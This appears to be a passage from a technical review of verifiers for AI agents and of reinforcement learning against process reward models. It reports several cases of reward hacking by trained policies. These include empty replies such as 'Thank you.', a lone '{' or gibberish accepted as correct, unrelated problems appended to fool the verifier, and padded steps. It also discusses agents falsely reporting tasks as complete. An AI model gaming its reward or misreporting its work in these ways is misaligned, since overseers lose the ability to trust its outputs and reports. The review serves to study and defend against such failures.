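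In VEGAS, the policy proposes 16 actions, each with its reasoning. A verifier writes five separate analyses of each action, each ending in "yes" or "no", and the agent takes the action with the highest share of "yes". For example, an agent looking for "a sports object" proposed picking up a sponge, and the verifier rejected this because a sponge isn't a sports object.

Training such a verifier requires examples of mistakes, but the available recordings contained only successful runs. The researchers used o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to write a failed version of each run, in which the agent might take the wrong object, put it in the wrong place, or try to pick up a tennis racket before finding it. They also used o3 to write explanations of whether each action was right. The invented mistakes may differ from the ones a real agent makes.

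| Method | LangR | EB-ALFRED |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 65% | 44% |
| With an untrained verifier | 64% | 44% |
| With the trained verifier | 71% | 49% |

Both benchmarks use unfamiliar instructions or tasks. The policy and verifier are versions of the same 3-billion-parameter model. The untrained verifier wrote analyses too, so reasoning alone was not enough. The trained verifier also helped larger policies it had never been trained with, raising one with 72 billion parameters from 30% to 38% on EB-ALFRED.

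A verifier that received no images did equally well on LangR and only 1.5 points worse on EB-ALFRED. It relied on the policy's own description of the scene, so, as with the misread bar chart, it is unlikely to detect a false description. Singhi and colleagues suspect that these benchmarks contain few situations where fine visual details matter.

They also used o3 to judge how often at least one candidate was right. On LangR, this was 68% of the time with two candidates and 89% with ten. VEGAS still acts in the other 11% of cases because, like the robot systems above, it always takes the highest-scoring candidate. A system would need a calibrated score to refuse or ask a person instead. A slow agent has time to ask. VEGAS takes 8 seconds per action with 16 candidates, even though it runs its 96 model calls in parallel, compared with 3 seconds for the policy alone.

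### Before and after a click

When an agent operates a phone or a website, checking a click beforehand can prevent a mistake, but the verifier must predict what the click will do. If the verifier checks afterwards, it can use the new screen as evidence, but the agent may have already sent a message or placed an order.

Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) use both in *Guiding VLM Agents with Process Rewards at Inference Time for GUI Navigation*. In their system, GuidNav, a general model such as GPT-4o proposes several actions for the current screen. A smaller vision-language model scores each action based on the instruction, the screenshot and a written summary of earlier steps. The agent then executes the highest-scoring action. At the end of a run, a model judges whether the task succeeded. If it judges that the run failed, it writes down what went wrong, and the agent tries again with that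 note.

The scoring model learned from human demonstrations and from runs by a vision-language model. Every demonstrated action got a label of 1. Actions from the vision-language model's runs were labeled by how well they served the task, even if they differed from what a person had done. A verifier trained on these labels should penalize alternative routes less than one trained on RoboMonkey's labels.

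Single-step tests are less tolerant. On recorded phone tasks, they compare the agent's action with the person's, so opening an app by searching for it can count as wrong if the person tapped its icon. The next screen comes from the recording whatever the agent did, so a mistake doesn't affect later steps. In a live test, the agent has to deal with the results of its actions.

Hu and colleagues report an improvement of 3.4% in step accuracy and around 33% in task success on a live phone system, where people judged 120 tasks. These figures are compatible, because small gains per step accumulate. An agent that is right at 80% of steps completes 26% of six-step tasks without a mistake. At 83% per step, it completes 33%, a quarter more. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one, so real results can differ a lot in either direction.

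Task success reached 71.6% with reflection and retries, but many real tasks don't allow extra attempts. These average gains don't show whether GuidNav's verifier would become less reliable if the agent proposed more actions.

### Deciding that the task is done

In the robot tests, the verifier doesn't decide when to stop. HDH's simulated attempts end as soon as the simulator detects that every object is in its place, or after 520 movements. On the real robot, a person labels the result, and an attempt lasts at most 40 seconds. A robot in someone's home has no simulator to detect that the mug is on the plate, so it might keep moving and knock the mug off again. The automatic stop prevents this mistake in the test. Success rates from such tests therefore depend on a reliable signal of completion, which a deployed system would have to produce itself.

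GuidNav has to judge whether a task is complete, because that judgment determines whether it retries. Suppose an agent completes a task in 40% of attempts, and its judge accepts 90% of completed attempts and 20% of failed ones. Out of 100 attempts, the judge accepts 36 that succeeded and 12 that failed, so one in four tasks the agent reports as done is not done. More retries don't change this share, just as a larger budget doesn't help a system that samples until a verifier accepts an answer.

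The user may not discover a false completion until much later, for example when a parcel doesn't arrive. Rejecting a successful attempt can also cause harm. In this example, the judge rejects 4 of the 40 successful attempts, and the agent starts again. If nothing resets the device or the account between attempts, the agent repeats a completed task in about 8% of cases. Repeating a weather search wastes a few seconds, but repeating a bank transfer sends the money twice.

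## Training a reasoner against its verifier

A verifier's score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Unlike search, training updates the generator after every batch, which changes what it samples next.

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question, GRPO samples a group of solutions, scores them and gives each one an advantage:

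advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

It then makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Because of the division, a small difference in score can count as much as a large one. If three solutions to the pencil problem score 0.90 and a fourth scores 0.95, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0.

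In a simplified model of this training, initially 30% of solutions to the pencil problem are right and score 0.90, 0.7% are wrong but fool the verifier and score 1.00, and the rest are wrong and score 0.10. Each round of training multiplies the probability of every solution by e^score, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

| Rounds of training | 0 | 5 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
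| Right | 30% | 93% | 85% | 44% | 10% |
| Misleading | 0.7% | 4% | 15% | 56% | 90% |
| Average score | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The first few rounds of training are very useful because the verifier rejects ordinary mistakes. After that, training reinforces almost nothing except the verifier's errors. The curve resembles overoptimisation by best-of-N. After 60 rounds, a single sample is misleading 90% of the time, a rate that best-of-N would need a pool of about 330 samples to reach.

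### High scores on unsolved problems

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024 problems, with a PRM's score as the only reward. They tried two PRMs. Skywork's predicts success, so they used its score for the last step. Qwen's checks for the first error, so they used its lowest step score.

With the Skywork verifier, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. With the Qwen verifier, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

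When the reward is the lowest step score, adding a step can lower the reward but never raise it. Suppose the empty opening sentence, which contains no error, scores 0.99, and the three correct steps of the pencil problem score 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97. The full solution gets a reward of 0.95 and the opening alone gets 0.99, so GRPO reinforces stopping after the opening.

Tiwari and colleagues then tested how much of the Skywork score came from style. They took the trained policy's solutions to problems from AIME 2025, which it had not trained on, and reworded them without changing the mathematics.

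| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording the solutions removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. The remaining 57% doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, because a reworded solution keeps its length, structure and apparent complexity, which the verifier may also overrate.

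### What the verifiers notice

The same team also tested 7-billion-parameter versions of both verifiers without any training. They altered existing solutions or their accompanying questions and measured the average change in score.

| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution paired with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
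| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording ordinary solutions hardly affected their scores, but rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered their scores by 0.169. This suggests that training had pushed the policy towards wording that the verifier overrates.

The results for mismatched questions are inconsistent. Tiwari and colleagues write that the Skywork verifier reliably penalizes the mismatch, typically by about 0.8, while the Qwen verifier largely misses it. But the averages in their summary table, given above, show a larger penalty from the Qwen verifier, so it is unclear which one is better at detecting the mismatch.

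The Qwen verifier's score fell by 0.85 when the numbers in the question no longer matched an equally fluent solution, so their conclusion that current PRMs detect fluent text rather than correct reasoning is too strong for this verifier. But its score barely changed when there was no question. This is partly reasonable for a verifier of individual steps, since 48 − 15 = 33 is correct whatever the question. If the score is used as a training reward, though, the policy can be rewarded for correct statements that don't answer the question.

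The team optimised text to raise verifier scores, and this text fooled the small Skywork verifier but not Qwen's. During training, however, the policy fooled Qwen's verifier with one ordinary sentence.

The training experiment was a harsh test because the policy could solve almost none of the problems. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a correct solution. In the other groups, GRPO compares only wrong solutions and reinforces whatever makes some score higher than others. Checking answers against the answer key would have taught this policy little too, but it would not have rewarded wrong solutions. The experiment also used few problems, verifiers from only two families and no reward for correct outcomes. It shows that a PRM can fail completely as the only reward, but not how often this would happen with a stronger policy on problems of suitable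 difficulty.

### Padding and empty replies

In *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), the policies, training problems and PRM were better matched. The policies had up to 7 billion parameters and were trained on about 8,000 MATH problems. The strongest solved 72% of MATH test problems before this training. The PRM was trained on the human labels in PRM800K.

Reinforcement learning usually credits a reasoning step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. When Cheng and colleagues used this method, training collapsed at training step 25. Reasoning steps in which the policy only thought about the problem scored well, so it learned to write those and leave the problem unsolved. When they based the credit on the lowest reasoning-step score instead, training lasted until training step 270.

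Each way of combining step scores creates a different shortcut. The table gives invented scores for four replies to the pencil problem.

| Reply | Step scores | Sum | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95, 0.90, 0.95 | 2.80 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | 0.95, 0.10, 0.95 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Wrong, with 20 restatements | as above, plus 20 × 0.99 | 21.80 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| One empty sentence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

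A policy can inflate the sum or average of its step scores by padding its solution, and the average or lowest score by replying with an empty sentence. In the collapse at training step 270, the policy used the second method, replying "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or writing nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point. An opening that would be harmless in a full solution therefore gets the same high score when it is the whole reply.

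Before that collapse, the PRM was a useful reward. The best checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 39.5% before training and 48.3% after training on correct answers. Training with the PRM was also faster, reaching the same MATH accuracy as training on correct answers in about 30% of the steps.

Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems prevented the collapse in the main experiment and raised the average to 53.3%. Almost all of that gain comes from one benchmark, AMC 2023, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Excluding AMC 2023, the average is 46.0% with the added answers and 45.4% with the PRM alone. The evidence is therefore stronger for the improvement in stability than for the gain in accuracy.

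Rewarding correct answers did not prevent every collapse. When Cheng and colleagues trained a different policy and doubled the weight of the PRM's rewards, training failed at step 365. The policy had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, so the answer check rewarded them. The PRM didn't penalize the repetition, which was absent from its training data. Within five updates, the policy had stopped solving problems.

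### A verifier with the answer in front of it

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers that have an easier task than a PRM because they are given the correct answer and only check whether the policy's answer is equivalent to it.

Hand-written rules can do this comparison and accept almost no wrong answers, but they reject about one right answer in seven because its format differs. Huang and colleagues therefore had a language model recheck every answer the rules rejected. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with several versions of this verifier.

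| Second opinion from | Best average accuracy | Reward hacking detected |
|---|---|---|
| No model, rules only | 55.0% | no |
| A small reasoning model without verifier training | 57.3% | no |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a verifier | 55.6% | after about 450 iterations |
| General-verifier, another fine-tuned model | 57.0% | no |

Fine-tuning made the small model a better verifier on ordinary answers. Of the correct answers that the rules rejected, it accepted 62%, up from 49% before fine-tuning, and its approvals were more often correct. But when it was used to train a policy, the reward it gave suddenly jumped while GPT-4o rated the same policy's answers lower. The policy had started to answer with a single "{" or long strings of gibberish, which the verifier accepted as equivalent to the reference answer, and accuracy then collapsed. On two other training sets, one of mathematics and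 one of general science, training with the fine-tuned verifier gave worse results than training with the rules alone.

The version without fine-tuning was not much harder to fool. In a separate test with meaningless answers, it accepted lone symbols 24% of the time, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned version, and gibberish 21% of the time, compared with 11%. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit these flaws. Chance may also have played a part, because training can only reinforce answers the policy has already produced.

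Fine-tuning doesn't always cause this problem. General-verifier and xVerify, both fine-tuned models, showed no sign of reward hacking in training. xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing an analysis, accepted at most about 1% of the meaningless answers in each of the main categories, and its rewards in training stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues recommend direct verifiers like xVerify because they argue that a misleading answer can influence the analysis a generative verifier writes, and therefore its verdict.

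### A written verifier that held up

The results in *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) conflict with that recommendation. The best reward came from a verifier that writes an analysis of each step. To train it without answer keys, the researchers had a 32-billion-parameter model check every solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the results, then used its final yes-or-no verdict as the reward for a 7-billion-parameter policy.

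At first, this failed. The policy attempted the given problem, then appended an unrelated problem it could solve, along with the solution. The verifier judged the appended solution and approved. Within 50 to 100 steps the reward reached its maximum, and test accuracy then dropped to almost zero. In effect, the policy had learned to exploit the mismatch between question and solution that Tiwari and colleagues tested by hand.

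Rahman and colleagues fixed this by rewarding a solution only if it contains exactly one answer and no text after it. With that rule, the policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on correct answers. Some of these benchmarks are small, but the lead was similar, 3.7 points, when they averaged over 16 answers per question.

Training against a verifier that lacks the answers can produce a better policy than training against the answer key. One possible reason is that this verifier is twice the policy's size and was trained from a still larger model, so its verdicts contain information that the policy lacks. It can also reject a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. A verifier trained on the same step labels but without the written analysis produced a policy that averaged 44.1%, about the same as the policy trained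 against the answer key.

Basing the reward on the step verdicts as well as the final one gave the policy more ways to gain reward. When the share of correct steps made up 40% of the reward, the policy split simple operations into many small steps. One solution grew from 19 steps early in training to 39 later, with ordinary additions spread over several lines. Another method divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, and the policy learned to put its whole solution into one step.

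The most accurate method, selective advantage, uses a step's verdict only if it agrees with the result for the whole solution:

| Solution's reward | Step judged correct | Step judged incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| At or above the group average | make it more likely | leave it unchanged |
| Below the group average | leave it unchanged | make it less likely |

Suppose a low-scoring solution to the pencil problem contains the correct step 4 × 12 = 48, followed by a wrong step that gives all 48 pencils to the friends. An ordinary update would discourage both steps, while selective advantage discourages only the second. On three benchmarks, selective advantage reached 44.0%, compared with 41.1% when the final verdict set the reward for every step and 38% for training on correct answers.

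Agreement between the two judgments offers limited protection because both come from the same verifier. If the verifier approves a wrong solution and every step in it, selective advantage reinforces them all. Without a penalty on the number of steps, the policy again wrote longer and longer solutions. The verifier missed most of the errors in these solutions, so selective advantage had few disagreements to filter out.

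Rahman and colleagues also tried training without a verifier, rewarding each answer that matched the majority among 16 samples. After 150 steps, the policy had learned to give identical wrong answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar collapse on science questions. A policy calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but gave 0 as its final answer, as it did for an unrelated question about a spinning wheel. It received the full reward because all its samples agreed.

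### Tying the score to real outcomes

When correct answers are available, training can count the learned score only for responses that reach the correct answer. *LongTraceRL* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about long documents, with an extra reward for meeting a rubric. The average result was 59.0 when only correct answers could earn the extra reward, and 57.1 when wrong answers could earn it too. In the second case, the policy also drifted towards listing plausible names from the documents. The restriction doesn't make the rubric more accurate, but it removes the extra reward for meeting the rubric with a wrong answer.

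Another approach is to use the learned score early and then remove it. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that earned rewards for good working habits, such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on its edits. After about 30 updates, this reward kept rising while the quality of the finished videos fell. The paper suggests that the agent overused these habits and ran out of its limited number of actions. Reducing the reward's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 eased the problem. The simplified model at the start of this section also supports stopping early, since almost all the benefit came in the first few rounds. But the right moment to stop is hard to find without measuring real outcomes.

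### What this means for a fixed generator

A verifier's results in search are little help in predicting how it will hold up in training. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained two verifiers on the same solutions, one using human labels for each step and the other using a language model's own probabilities that each step was correct. When the verifiers chose among eight answers, their accuracy was almost the same, at 60.0% and 60.1%.

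The two verifiers behaved very differently as training rewards. With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy, the verifier trained on human labels led to collapse within 50 iterations. The other lasted the whole run without signs of reward hacking and produced a more accurate policy than using correct answers as the reward did. With a general-purpose policy of the same size, both verifiers eventually failed. Gadetsky and colleagues investigated the difference but have not fully explained it.

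A verifier that fails in training may still be useful for choosing among a few answers, because a fixed generator seldom produces the replies that exploit it. If an untrained policy writes only the empty opening sentence once in a million attempts, a pool of 64 samples would contain that reply for about one question in 16,000. A simple rule that every candidate must include an answer would remove it. In the measure that Gao and colleagues used, best-of-64 can shift the distribution of answers by at most 3.2, while a policy trained to always give that one-in-a-million reply has shifted by 13.8.

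A verifier's flaws carry over from training to search. A verifier that ignores the question in training will also ignore it during a search, and a rule based on the lowest step score will still favour short, empty solutions. Beam search can reach such solutions sooner than best-of-N because it selects after every step, and Snell and colleagues found some that were only one or two steps long. Tests with altered questions and solutions are therefore useful for both training and search. The rates measured in training don't carry over, however. The 43% describes one policy after training against one verifier, and it doesn't predict how often best-of-N would choose style over substance.

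Training against a verifier can also make it less useful for later search. If every answer from the trained policy scores close to 1.0, ranking by that score is little better than picking at random. The verifier's errors also matter most for these answers, because training has favoured answers that the verifier overrates. A separate verifier with different weaknesses would have a better chance of finding the right ones.
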